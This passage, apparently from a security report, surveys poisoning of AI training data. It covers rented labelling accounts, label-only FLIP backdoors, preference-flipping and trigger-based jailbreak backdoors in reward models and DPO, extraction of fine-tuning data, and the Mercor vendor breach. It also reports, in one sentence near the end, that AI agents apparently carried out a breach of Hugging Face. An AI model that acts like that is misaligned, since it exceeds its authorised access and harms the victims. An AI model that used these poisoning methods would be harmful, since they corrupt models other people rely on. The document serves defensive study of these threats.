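Identifying the spammers was difficult too. Scale advised supervisors to check entries with ZeroGPT, a tool meant to recognise text from ChatGPT. Xu and Malkin cite several studies that found such detectors unreliable, especially on short answers, so the tool probably flagged some honest workers. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* describes company spreadsheets that anyone could read, which listed some contractors as "cheating" and others as "mistakenly banned".

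### Rented accounts and false identities

Differences in pay between countries have created a market in labelling accounts. Briefly's *AI training is booming* quotes a Business Insider investigation that found at least 100 Facebook groups selling access to real and fake accounts. Meta removed about 40 groups and pieces of content after the reporters contacted it.

AlgorithmWatch tested the market by posing as buyers and sellers. A man with a Kenyan phone number, who called himself Felix, began opening an Outlier account in the name of a supposed Spanish resident. He used a residential proxy, which sends internet traffic through somebody's home connection, to appear to be in Spain. The reporters stopped when Outlier asked for photo identification, so their test shows how someone can borrow a willing person's identity, but not whether Outlier would have approved the account.

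Felix said he obtained ten working accounts a day. Sellers' claims deserve some suspicion, since another seller took $100 from the reporters and delivered nothing. Evidence from people who do the work is somewhat better. When the reporters advertised an account in return for 60% of its earnings, six people in Kenya responded. One showed them a Canadian account he had used the week before and said its owner let him keep half the pay. Another said Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. This suggests that Outlier's checks work at least some of the time, but also that one person may have controlled 40 accounts.

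Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it investigates suspicious accounts. It did not directly answer whether the person who signs up is the person who does the work.

A worker using a false identity may still produce good labels. The man with the Canadian account said he avoided suspension by doing good work, and he may well have been more careful than the account's owner. Customers can also be wrong about who labels their data even when no worker has broken a rule. *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership*, on the website of the sociologist Antonio Casilli, cites an investigation by the Kenyan outlet Africa Uncensored, which found that companies recruited highly qualified "AI tutors" and left them idle for months while others did the work for minimal wages.

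None of these reports describes a worker who mislabelled data to make a model behave in a particular way. The spammers wanted easy money, and the people renting accounts wanted better pay. For security, the account market is more worrying than random spam, which has no target. An attacker with 40 accounts could make the same false answer appear to come from 40 people.

### Planting a backdoor with labels alone

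A conventional backdoor attack on an image classifier changes both pictures and labels. The attacker adds a trigger to pictures of trucks and labels them "deer", so the trained model learns to classify any truck with that trigger as a deer. FLIP, the attack that Jha and colleagues introduced in 2023, gets the same result by changing only labels, so none of the training pictures contains the trigger.

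During training, each example pushes the model's parameters in some direction. Pictures of trucks with the trigger and the label "deer" push the model towards associating the trigger with deer. FLIP uses clean pictures that push the model in nearly the same direction when they have the wrong label. To find them, the attacker trains a model with a conventional backdoor and records how its parameters change. The attacker then searches for wrong labels on the clean pictures that would produce similar changes, and keeps only the most useful ones.

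Jha and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes. The trigger was a faint wave pattern across the whole picture. Changing 1,500 labels, or 3%, made the model classify 99.8% of trucks with the trigger as deer, while accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 92.4% to 89.9%. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) repeated the experiment and reported a success rate of 99.7%, with accuracy on ordinary pictures falling by about three points. In the original tests, changing 500 labels still gave a success rate of 87.2%, but changing 150 gave only 12.4%.

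The attack succeeded less often in other tests with 1,500 changed labels. Its success rate was 69.5% on VGG-19, a different type of network, and 29.9% when the trigger was three altered pixels. It was about 40% when the developer started with a large model that already recognised images and retrained only its final layer. This last result may be the most relevant today, since many developers adapt existing models, but it comes from a single dataset.

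### Why random mistakes do much less

Jha and colleagues also relabelled 1,500 randomly chosen pictures of trucks as deer, and the success rate was only 23.0%. Choosing the trucks whose pixels most resembled the trigger raised it to 32.0%. FLIP does better because it accounts for the labels' combined effect on training, which isn't visible in individual pictures.

Even the randomly chosen trucks differed from careless errors, because all of them were labelled as deer. CIFAR-10 has 90 possible combinations of a true class and a wrong one. If careless workers spread 1,500 mistakes evenly among them, only about 17 trucks would be labelled as deer. The other mistakes would push the model in many directions unrelated to the trigger. The researchers did not test this, but the effect would almost certainly be far below 23%.

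Relabelling all 5,000 trucks raised the success rate to 94.9%, but accuracy fell to about 83%. One would expect a loss of nearly ten points if the model had stopped recognising one class in ten. A developer would notice that loss, but could mistake a loss of two or three points for ordinary labelling noise.

FLIP's changes are easier to notice if someone looks at the pictures. Dey and Islam found that 1,297 of the 1,500 wrong labels were on trucks, so 26% of all the trucks were mislabelled. A person who checked 20 trucks at random would expect to find about five with wrong labels. An attacker can reduce this risk by choosing classes that people confuse, such as dogs and cats, because the wrong labels could more easily pass for honest mistakes. When Dey and Islam used FLIP to make a model classify dogs with the trigger as cats, it succeeded 94.7% of the time. A clean model already made this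 error 6.1% of the time, so the attack was responsible for slightly less than the full 94.7%.

### What an attacker would need

To use FLIP, an attacker mainly needs to see the pictures before submitting the labels and to control the labels of the chosen ones. Knowing the developer's exact model is less important, since labels designed for one version of ResNet, a common network, worked 98.0% of the time on another. FLIP also needs little computing power. The researchers estimate that a basic attack takes just under an hour on one graphics processor.

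The next table gives the results when the attacker had only part of CIFAR-10 and changed 1,500 labels within it. The middle column shows how careless the attacker's work would look on average.

| Share of pictures the attacker had | Wrong labels in that share | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15% | 21.8% |
| 40% | 7.5% | 74.1% |
| 60% | 5% | 92.4% |
| 80% | 3.75% | 98.5% |
| 100% | 3% | 99.8% |

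An ordinary worker's situation is very different from the one in the first row. A worker who labels a random 1% of the pictures gets 500, including only about 15 of the 1,500 that FLIP would choose from the full dataset. Many platforms also show items one at a time, so the worker has to submit each label before seeing the rest.

Renting more accounts helps less than it seems if the platform takes a majority vote. With three randomly assigned accounts per picture, an attacker who controls a share *p* of the accounts decides the following share of the labels:

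3*p*² − 2*p*³

Forty accounts out of 1,000 would decide only about 0.5% of the labels. Deciding 20% would take about 290 accounts, and FLIP usually failed even with control of 20% of CIFAR-10's labels. If each picture gets only one label, 40 accounts would control 4%.

A worker could more easily follow a simple rule. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) describes an earlier attack on models that list every object in a picture. The trigger is a combination of objects, such as a pedestrian, a car and a traffic light. The attacker falsifies the labels of pictures with this combination, for example by leaving out the pedestrian. This takes no computation and no advance view of the dataset, so a worker could do it with whatever pictures arrive. One worker would still see only a few of the relevant pictures, and the attacker cannot add the trigger to an arbitrary picture later. But streets with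 all three objects are common, so such a backdoor could cause harm without any further action by the attacker.

A labelling company is in almost exactly the position that FLIP assumes. The customer sends it all the pictures and waits days or weeks for the labels. An employee with access to the finished file could change 1,500 labels without involving any of the labellers, and checks on individual labellers would not reveal it. FLIP changes only the labels, so a customer that took the pictures itself may feel safer than it is. At least one method for screening the finished dataset can remove nearly all of FLIP's effect, but only if the customer thinks to use it. A company that also supplies the pictures does not need FLIP, since it can add the trigger directly.

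Developers who replace human labellers with a model give similar control to whoever supplies that model. Jha and colleagues used a model with a conventional backdoor to label clean pictures, and the backdoor's success rate in a second model trained on those labels was only 0.2%. The success rate rose to 98.7% when they designed the labels with a version of FLIP that gives each picture a score for every class instead of a single answer. An attacker would need to know which pictures the developer planned to label, which is easy to guess if the developer uses a public dataset.

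## Manipulated preference judgements and fine-tuning examples

Anyone can look at a picture and see whether a labeller has marked a truck as a deer. Developers of language models also ask labellers which of two responses is better, and that question often has no correct answer. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* that even manual review cannot reliably identify malicious judgements, because a strange choice may reflect unusual taste. People who write whole fine-tuning examples have even more influence. A study from September 2026 found that these writers can also use their examples to extract other people's contributions from the trained model.

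### How comparisons become scores

A reward model reads a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a score *r*. Developers usually train it with the Bradley–Terry model, which has the same form as the formula behind Chatbot Arena's rankings. The probability that a judge prefers answer *a* to answer *b* is the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

P(*a* beats *b*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*))))

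Equal scores give a probability of 50%. For each preference pair, training adjusts the reward model to give a higher probability to the answer the judge chose. If a share *p* of judges prefers *a*, the best-fitting score difference is log(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

Suppose 80% of judges prefer *a*. The fitted reward difference is log(0.80 / 0.20) = 1.39. If an attacker flips 5% of the comparisons at random, *a* wins 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 77% of the time. The difference falls only slightly, to 1.21, and the reward model still scores *a* higher.

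Suppose the whole dataset consists of pairs like this one, and the attacker flips every comparison on one narrow topic, such as a particular drug, that makes up 5% of the data. On that topic *a* now wins only 20% of the time, so the difference becomes −1.39 and the model scores the worse answer higher. On other topics the difference stays at 1.39. A real reward model would not separate the topics this cleanly, but the same number of flips does far more damage when they are concentrated on one topic.

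The targeted attack is also harder to notice. Developers often test a reward model on comparisons they held back from training. If those came from the same judges, with the same flips, the model with the reversed topic matches 80% of them, as a clean model would. Random flips would lower this to 77%. To find the reversed topic, the developer needs enough judgements about that drug from an independent group.

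When the developer trains the language model on these scores, a penalty with strength β keeps it from moving too far from the original model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead uses the language model's own probabilities as the score:

*r*(answer) = β log(new probability of the answer / original probability)

With DPO, a flipped pair therefore pushes the language model directly towards the worse answer.

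### Flipping judgements

The experiments from 2023 and 2024 used models that are now obsolete, so they are better evidence of how the attacks work than of how much poisoned data it would take to compromise a current model.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced RankPoison in *On the Exploitability of Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*. In this attack, the attacker can change which answer is marked as preferred but cannot edit the prompts or answers. The goal was to make a model write longer answers, which cost more because providers commonly charge by the token. RankPoison first selects comparisons in which the shorter answer was preferred and a clean reward model gives both answers similar scores. It then flips the preferences in those with the largest difference in length. Flipping comparisons with similar scores does less harm to the safety behaviour they are meant to teach,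 so the developer is less likely to notice.

The researchers trained LLaMA-7B on a safety dataset of 330,000 comparisons and flipped the preferences in 5% of them. As a baseline, they also flipped 5% at random from the comparisons that the shorter answer had won.

| Training data | Average answer length | Prompts with a longer answer than the clean model's | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 63.1 tokens | – | 7.4% |
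| Random flips | 73.5 tokens | 57.1% | 13.7% |
| RankPoison | 85.6 tokens | 73.1% | 9.9% |

A labeller who cannot edit prompts can still create a backdoor if the prompts already contain a suitable trigger. When Wang and colleagues flipped comparisons only for questions containing the word "How", answers to those questions became 24% longer. Answers to other questions also became 14% longer, so the trigger only partly controlled the behaviour.

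A narrower goal can require far fewer flips. Wu and colleagues tried to raise or lower a reward model's scores for target answers. In a test of safety training with LLaMA-7B, flipping 0.3% of the comparisons worked nearly 100% of the time. One of their simpler methods flips the comparisons most similar to the target, much like reversing one topic in the example above. Attacks in other settings, including recommendations and simulated robots, often required flipping 1–10% of the comparisons, and the best method varied by setting.

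In 2026, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues asked how many flips an attacker really needs. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* starts with a reward model that scores each answer as a weighted sum of *n* features. The judgements affect the fitted weights only through *n* totals, one for each feature. If there are many more comparisons than features, different sets of flips can produce the same totals and therefore the same reward model. The attacker looks for the smallest change ζ that satisfies

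Φζ = Φζ₀

where ζ₀ is the original set of flips and Φ contains the feature differences between the two answers in each pair.

The researchers applied this method to RankPoison's flips and trained three models with DPO. The method reduced the number of flips by 20–30% on a dataset of 160,800 comparisons and by 8–13% on one of 73,907. It did not reduce the number on a dataset of 3,820, which had fewer training examples than the models had features.

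On the largest dataset, flipping fewer labels weakened the attack. Phi-3.5-mini's answers were 55% longer than normal after the original attack but only 27% longer after the reduced one, and the effect was also weaker in the other two models. The theory assumes that the model's features stay fixed and that a label can be partly flipped, whereas DPO changes the whole model and a real judgement is either flipped or not. As with RankPoison, the attacker also has to see the whole labelled dataset, so a labelling company is again better placed to carry out the attack than an ordinary labeller.

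### Adding new pairs

Many developers train on public preference datasets, some of which accept or collect material from strangers. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker who adds complete preference pairs to such datasets. The attacker wants the model to mention, positively or negatively, a chosen company, organisation or group, such as Coca-Cola or refugees.

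The researchers had another language model rewrite good answers to include the mention, then paired each rewritten answer with a bad one and marked the rewritten answer as better. Other pairs taught the reward model to give lower scores to mentions with the wrong sentiment. They added 3,500 pairs, or 1%, to a dataset built from Reddit votes and 2,000, or 4.6%, to one from Anthropic. They then trained a language model with 11 billion parameters in three rounds. In each round, the model wrote 32 answers to every prompt, and the researchers trained it on the one that the reward model scored highest.

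The attack succeeded in 18 of 24 combinations of dataset, target and sentiment. An attack counted as successful if the wanted mentions became more frequent over the rounds and appeared in at least 10% of answers at the end. Praise was easier to plant than criticism. In 10 of the 12 attempts to plant praise, it appeared in answers to at least 95% of test prompts.

A model that praises Coca-Cola in every answer would not stay in use for long. But the developer might not find the problem by testing the reward model, which agreed with about 72% of ordinary judgements whether or not its training data was poisoned. To avoid notice, an attacker would have to limit the mentions to relevant questions, and Baumgärtner and colleagues did not test this approach.

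The attack benefited from influencing the language model in two ways, through the reward model and through supervised fine-tuning on the winning answers. When the researchers had a clean reward model choose among the poisoned language model's answers, it rarely picked one with the planted mention unless most of the answers contained it. They therefore recommend using separate sources for fine-tuning and reward-model data. However, they tested the clean reward model only by re-ranking answers and did not train a language model with its choices.

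### Backdoors in human feedback

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2024) added a trigger to some prompts and marked the harmful answer as the better one. The trigger made the trained model more likely to comply with harmful requests, including ones that were not in the poisoned data. *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) reports in one place that this attack required poisoning 3–4% of the data, and in another 4–5%.

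They found that attacking DPO took much less poisoned data if the attacker chose the pairs carefully. Their method first trains a model on clean data, then flips the pairs in which that model most strongly favours the better answer. RankPoison does the opposite and flips close calls. Flipping clear-cut pairs makes each flip more powerful, but a reviewer would probably find it easier to see that the wrong answer had won.

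The dataset had 42,537 comparisons, and GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of answers from 1 to 5. After five passes through the data, Llama 2 7B scored 3.42 when 0.5% of the pairs, about 212, were carefully selected and poisoned. Poisoning randomly chosen pairs produced a similar score, 3.43, only at 4%. At 0.1%, careful selection had no advantage over random selection.

An outsider might struggle to repeat this, because the best pairs depend on the model. The top choices for Llama 2 had almost no overlap with those for Mistral 7B or Gemma 7B, and the top 0.5% for Mistral and Gemma overlapped by only 22%. Without a trigger, even carefully chosen flips had to cover 25% of the data to make the model generally harmful, which the researchers consider impractical.

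### Why models differ so much

Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested 22 models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters in *PoisonBench*. In one set of tests, they poisoned 3% of the preference pairs to make a model mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration when a prompt ended with "What do you think?" They measured success as the increase in the share of answers that included the mention, compared with a clean model.

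The average increase ranged from 0.7 percentage points for Yi-1.5-9B to 81.9 for Qwen-1.5-14B. Larger models were not consistently safer. In the Qwen-2.5 family, the increase rose from 31.0 points at 7 billion parameters to 78.3 at 14 billion, but in the Llama 2 family it fell from 66.9 at 7 billion to 12.0 at 13 billion.

A low score does not show that a model is safe. With the standard trigger, Llama-3-8B's mentions of Tesla rose by only 5.6 points. When the researchers changed the trigger to the out-of-place word "SUDO", they rose by 96.6 points. The benchmark may therefore measure how readily a model detects one ordinary sentence as much as its resistance to poisoning.

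The relationship between the poisoning rate and the damage is also less alarming than the paper suggests. For Llama-3-8B and Tesla, Fu and colleagues fitted

log *f* = 143.37*r* − 7.41

where *f* is the share of answers that mention Tesla and *r* is the poisoning rate. They conclude that even minimal poisoning can substantially change a model. But their formula gives a share of 0.06% with no poison, 0.07% at a rate of 0.1%, 0.25% at 1% and 4.5% at 3%. For this model and trigger, small amounts did almost nothing. The researchers varied the rate within one dataset, so the formula cannot show whether the rate or the number of poisoned pairs matters.

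In another set of tests, the researchers poisoned 5% of a different dataset so that the trigger would make answers worse in a chosen respect. Helpfulness fell by 21 to 58 points, while honesty fell by less than 12.

Dates also worked as triggers. The year given in the prompt was 2022 or 2023 in the clean pairs and 2024 or 2025 in the poisoned pairs. The trained models also gave unhelpful answers for 2026 and 2027, although neither year appeared in training. A developer who tested such a model only with dates before 2024 would miss this behaviour.

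### Rankers, contributors and platform operators

These experiments give attackers different kinds of access, so their poisoning rates are not directly comparable.

| Access | What the attacker can change | What limits the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking given answers | Which answer wins | The prompts and answers already exist, and others may judge the same pair |
| Contributing new pairs | The prompt, both answers and the judgement | The developer can reject the pairs or use them in only one stage |
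| Running the training | All the pairs, the settings and the finished model | The client can test the finished model |

Kusaka and colleagues consider the ranker the most realistic attacker. That seems right for a company that writes its own prompts and hires people to compare answers, but it is less convincing for datasets built from online forums. The Reddit dataset in Best-of-Venom takes its judgements from votes, so somebody with several accounts could post an answer and vote for it. The thumbs-up attack on chatbots shows that users who can only rate answers may still influence what the answers say.

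A platform that runs preference training for clients can carry out any attack that a ranker or contributor can, even after the client has checked the data. It can also make poisoned examples already in the data more effective without changing the data. In the DPO experiments by Pathmanathan and colleagues, a lower β and more passes through the data both strengthened the backdoor. These are ordinary settings, so a client might not question them even if the platform disclosed them.

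A client with its own copy of the pairs could train a small reward model on them and use it to score the finished model's answers. Low scores might be a sign that the platform had trained on something else. Best-of-Venom suggests that this would work only sometimes. A clean reward model preferred the planted answer to the original good one in 22% of cases on the Anthropic dataset but 65% on the Reddit one. The planted answers came from a capable language model and may have been better written than the average Reddit post. The test would also miss a backdoor unless the client happened to use the trigger.

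### Poisoned instruction examples

A contributor to supervised fine-tuning data can write the unwanted behaviour directly into the example answers, whereas in preference training a planted answer has to be chosen over another answer.

Much of the early work on poisoned instruction data dates from 2023. Wang and colleagues describe two attacks. In AutoPoison, Shu and colleagues automatically generated examples that made a model insert advertisements or refuse reasonable requests, and a small share of poisoned data was enough. In Virtual Prompt Injection, a backdoor attack by Yan and colleagues, poisoned examples make the model behave as if the user had added a hidden instruction, but only when a chosen trigger is present. The trigger can be an ordinary topic, which makes the examples look less suspicious than a string of random characters would.

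The fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues showed that a small number of such examples can be enough to plant a behaviour. Later preference training on data from another source might remove some of the effect, but the re-ranking test in Best-of-Venom suggests that this would work only while the planted behaviour was still rare.

### Extracting other people's contributions

The attacks described so far damage a model's behaviour. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) describes one that breaches confidentiality. In the paper's scenario, a company collects questions and answers from many contributors, fine-tunes a model on them and lets the public use it. One contributor wants to recover the questions that others submitted. This attacker knows the dataset's general subject but not the base model, and can see only the fine-tuned model's output text.

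The attacker submits ordinary questions with good answers. For each question, the attacker also submits a second example, in which the prompt asks for a question on that topic and the answer is the original question. This teaches the model to respond to such requests with questions from its training data. The researchers hoped the model would also output training questions the attacker had never seen.

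They fine-tuned four models on 5,040 clean examples, with and without 100 poisoned ones. They then asked the models for questions on about 400 topics in mathematics and coding, collecting an average of 100 responses per topic. They made more requests on topics where a separate model predicted the responses poorly, since those responses seemed more likely to come from the private data. The table gives the share of other people's training questions that at least one response reproduced almost word for word.

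| Model | Maths, clean | Maths, poisoned | Maths and coding, clean | Maths and coding, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.84% | 6.48% | 1.19% | 1.28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.31% | 2.77% | 1.90% | 6.07% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 1.85% | 4.47% | 1.21% | 5.53% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.38% | 8.44% | 1.84% | 2.59% |

For Qwen2.5-14B on the maths dataset, this means about 425 recovered questions instead of 120. With fifty poisoned examples, the rate there was at least as high, at 8.84%. In other cases poisoning made little difference, and the model that leaked most on one dataset leaked little on the other. The paper does not explain these differences.

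In all eight cases, the attack recovered more questions than a backdoor planted by the base model's supplier. The supplier had much more control, with about 49% of its own instruction data related to the backdoor, but its backdoor had to survive the company's fine-tuning. A platform that runs the fine-tuning itself needs neither attack, because the client has already given it the data.

Furukawa and Oprea also tested an attacker who can only chat with a hosted model whose conversations later become training data. This attacker controls the requests but not the responses. In this setting, the rate for Qwen2.5-14B on maths was 3.49%, compared with 8.44% from direct submissions and 2.38% without poison.

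### How serious the leak is

The percentages overstate what an attacker would know. The researchers could compare the responses with the real training questions, but an attacker would have tens of thousands of responses, many of them plausible questions the model had made up, and no list to check them against. The researchers also tested whether the stolen questions could help someone copy the company's model. They used the questions most similar to the real ones, which an attacker could not identify. Even then, questions extracted from the poisoned model worked only modestly better than those extracted from a clean model.

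The experiments also used public datasets of maths and coding problems, which contain no medical histories or private conversations, so it is untested whether the method would recover personal details equally well. A leaked exam question could still be valuable to a company that paid experts to write it.

The main tests trained the models to predict both the questions and the answers. Many developers train on the answers alone, which makes the model less likely to memorise the questions. Training this way reduced the leakage, but poisoning still increased it in most cases. The poisoned examples partly get around this defence because they put questions where the answers should be.

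The best of four automatic filters caught only 39% of the poisoned examples, and 63% of the examples it flagged were harmless. However, the researchers removed duplicate texts before running the filters, and the results for one filter imply that the 100 poisoned examples used only about five different requests. A company that counted repeated requests might have noticed the poisoned examples, at least until the attacker varied the wording.

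The company also has an advantage over the attacker because it knows the real training questions. Before releasing a model, it can prompt the model for questions on many topics and count how many of the responses match its training data. This check is worth doing even without an attacker, since all the clean models in the table reproduced between 1% and 2.4% of the questions.

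## Data vendors and dataset repositories

A data vendor has the combined access of a labeller, a contributor and a platform operator. It hires the people who write and grade examples, decides how to check their work, stores the results and delivers the finished file, usually for several developers at once. In March 2026, an intruder got into the systems of Mercor, a San Francisco company that supplies training data to OpenAI and Anthropic, and downloaded data, though no published account shows that anyone altered it. Public repositories, which host datasets for anyone to download, carry a different risk because the files under a trusted name can change.

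### One supplier, many customers

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other specialists to produce training data. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to Nolan's *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (2026), and Google, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026).

When several developers share a data vendor, a breach at that vendor can affect all of them, although sharing doesn't make a breach more likely. Suppose five developers each use a different vendor, and each vendor has a 5% chance of a serious breach in a given year. If the breaches are independent, the chance that all five developers are affected in the same year is about one in three million. If all five use the same vendor, the chance is 5%. In practice, breaches at separate vendors are not fully independent,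 since many vendors run the same software.

A developer could instead split its work among several vendors. Kannegieter's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* lists Surge AI, Turing, Handshake and micro1 among Mercor's competitors. If five vendors each have the same 5% risk, the chance that at least one is breached rises to about 23%, but each breach exposes only part of the developer's work. Splitting the work protects secrets better than it protects the model from poisoning. In fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough to poison the model, and a vendor that supplies a fifth of a large dataset could easily deliver that many.

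Many people also work on each project. El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei* describes a social worker in Florida whose Mercor team has 40 contractors. Her team uses fictional cases to write instructions for an AI model, a second team reviews the model's answers, and a third adds information. She estimates that hundreds of people work on the project.

A data vendor also relies on software written by people it has never dealt with. Cesarano and Monperrus measured 48 open-source projects that developers commonly use to build AI systems. The projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies, meaning other software they need to run. Counting the dependencies of those dependencies brings the total to 11,508 packages. A single vendor may use far fewer.

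### The Mercor breach

The intrusion at Mercor began with a vulnerability scanner called Trivy, which the makers of LiteLLM, the library for calling language models, used to check their software. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM, explain in *Security Townhall Updates* that their build system did not specify which version of Trivy to use, so it ran one that attackers had compromised. All the build steps shared one environment, which also held long-lasting passwords for publishing new releases, so the compromised scanner could read them.

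On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, a public repository of Python software. PyPI blocked them after about 40 minutes. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malicious code searched for cloud credentials, login keys and database passwords and sent them to the attackers. The Next Web dates the release to 27 March, but LiteLLM's record and Mercor's later account both point to the 24th.

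The extortion group Lapsus$ announced on 30 March that it had stolen data from Mercor. By 1 April, Mercor had confirmed a security incident. It described itself as one of thousands of companies affected by the LiteLLM compromise but did not immediately answer questions about Lapsus$, Smalley reported in *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*. The SANS Internet Storm Center (2026) called Mercor the first organisation to officially acknowledge being a victim of the campaign.

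Lapsus$ claimed to have about 4 TB of data, including 939 GB of source code, a 211 GB user database and roughly 3 TB of interview recordings and identity documents. Kannegieter reports an alleged asking price of $1 million. The group published samples, but a group that sells stolen data has a reason to exaggerate. Biometric Update's *AI company’s breached biometrics, ID document images make deepfake fraud easier* noted that Mercor had confirmed neither the authenticity nor the scale of the leak.

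Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely in early April. OpenAI said it was investigating but had not paused its projects. The first class action that The Next Web describes, dated 1 April, alleges that the breach exposed more than 40,000 people to identity theft and fraud. By 23 April, Mercor faced at least seven such lawsuits, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). Plaintiffs also accused Mercor of training clients' models on material that may belong to other companies, which would be a provenance problem even without a breach. Mercor strongly disputed the claims, calling them speculative.

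Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter of 25 June to the people affected, confirms that an intruder had access to some of the company's systems between 24 and 30 March and downloaded personal information. Mercor said it had detected and blocked the activity quickly, but these dates allow for about six days of access, ending on the day Lapsus$ announced the theft.

| Claim | Who made it | Mercor's position |
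|---|---|---|
| An intruder had access to some systems for up to six days | Mercor | Confirmed |
| The intruder downloaded personal information | Mercor | Confirmed |
| The stolen data came to about 4 TB and included source code | Lapsus$ | Unconfirmed as of April |
| Developers' labelling protocols and training strategies may have leaked | Press reports | No comment in the June letter |
| The intruder altered training data | Nobody | No comment in the June letter |

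teiss reports a broader admission by the company in its headline, *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*, but "client information" could mean anything from contact details to project files.

By July, Mercor had lost its work for Meta because of the breach, but it was in talks about a valuation of $20 billion, twice the earlier figure, according to *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026). If investors were willing to pay that much, they probably did not expect other customers to leave.

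### Theft and alteration

There is good evidence that the Mercor hackers stole data, which harms its confidentiality, but no evidence that they altered it, which would harm its integrity. Social Media Today's *Meta pauses all contracts with Mercor after breach* suggests that the hack could have compromised data integrity, but gives no example of a changed file.

Lapsus$ also had little to gain from changing the data, since it could sell an accurate copy. But stolen credentials can let an intruder alter data as well as copy it. Mercor has not said publicly what the intruder's credentials allowed, and six days is plenty of time to edit a few hundred examples.

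To rule out alteration, a client would first have to separate the data it received before 24 March from the data Mercor still held. The client's copies of earlier deliveries should be safe, unless the intruder also found passwords to the client's storage. If the client has since downloaded a file again, it can compare the file's hash with one it recorded on first delivery. A hash calculated after the intrusion wouldn't reveal a change, because it would match the altered file.

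Work that was unfinished during those six days is harder to check. The client would need several kinds of record from Mercor:

- logs of every change to stored files, and of who was logged in at the time
- the edit history of each label or answer, with its earlier value
- a backup from before 24 March

The records would also have to come from a system where the intruder could not edit or delete them. They may be scattered across several products. Mercor's help pages, cited in TechInformed's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to compromised LiteLLM packages*, list Slack, Airtable and Notion among the tools that projects can use.

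LiteLLM's investigation shows how much easier it is to check software for tampering. The company downloaded its earlier releases, calculated their hashes, scanned them for signs of the attack and compared their contents with the source code in a separate repository. It declared the previous 20 PyPI versions clean, and an outside security firm reviewed that finding. A training example written by a doctor usually has no separate copy to compare it with. If somebody changed the only stored copy, even the doctor might not remember the original wording.

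A client who checks only a sample of the data can easily miss tampering. Suppose an intruder altered 50 examples in a dataset of 100,000, and the client checks 1,000 at random. Each altered example has a 1% chance of being in the sample, so the client would miss all 50 with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. An altered example that did appear in the sample might also look ordinary.

In July 2026, an attacker broke into Hugging Face, a widely used platform for sharing models and datasets. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026) reports that the attacker gained access to some internal datasets and several credentials. The company said it had verified that its software packages were clean, but for public models and datasets it said only that it had so far found no evidence of tampering. The second statement is weaker because incomplete logs might not show tampering.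 OpenAI later found that its own agents had likely carried out the attack, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

### How stolen guidelines could help an attacker

Theft can still make later manipulation easier. The Next Web, citing Wired, reports that the Mercor breach may have exposed developers' data selection criteria and labelling protocols.

A grading guide for medical answers might award points for naming the right drug, giving the standard dose and advising the patient to see a doctor. Someone who has the guide can write an answer that earns every point but also contains a false claim about mixing the drug with alcohol, and a reviewer who follows the guide may approve it. Knowing a developer's selection criteria would similarly help someone plant text on the web that passes the developer's filters.

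A stolen list of gold questions would be even more useful. Gold questions are tasks with known answers that a vendor mixes into normal work to measure accuracy. If 50 of a labeller's 1,000 tasks are gold questions and the labeller falsifies 100 answers at random, about five of the false answers will be on gold questions. With the list, the labeller can answer all 50 gold questions correctly and falsify 100 other answers.

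Guidelines are not very secret, because everyone on a project has to read them. An attacker could get one project's guidelines by joining the project or paying someone who has. A vendor breach could expose the guidelines for many projects, along with the answers to gold questions and the checking rules, which ordinary workers never see. A vendor can change stolen passwords in a day, but replacing gold questions takes longer, and the developer may not want to change the guidelines because they describe what it considers a good answer.

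### What a client can see of its vendor

A client sees the delivered file and whatever records the vendor agrees to share. The records might include an account number for each labeller, the time spent on each item and the name of a main subcontractor. Some vendors may share much more. PYMNTS reports that plaintiffs accuse Mercor of monitoring contractors' computers and sharing the results with clients.

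Screenshots from a contractor's computer would not show which software the vendor uses to store the work, who administers it or which other firms can log in. An account number doesn't identify the person doing the work, because some people rent accounts from others. Cesarano and Monperrus found that current systems for certifying the origin of software cannot represent how AI systems are made from the inputs of many separate organisations.

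A vendor may not know all of its own suppliers. LiteLLM warned that another program companies used could have automatically downloaded and installed a malicious version of LiteLLM. Outsiders sometimes learn about a vendor's suppliers only after something goes wrong. One lawsuit over the Mercor breach also names LiteLLM and Delve AI as vendors, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Talent Recruiter Mercor Hit With Suit Over March Data Breach*.

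Mercor keeps its contractors from knowing whose AI they are training, according to Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI to Do Human*, which cites *New York Magazine*. A contractor who noticed that someone had rewritten finished answers could report it to Mercor but would not know which developer to warn.

### Changing names and files in public repositories

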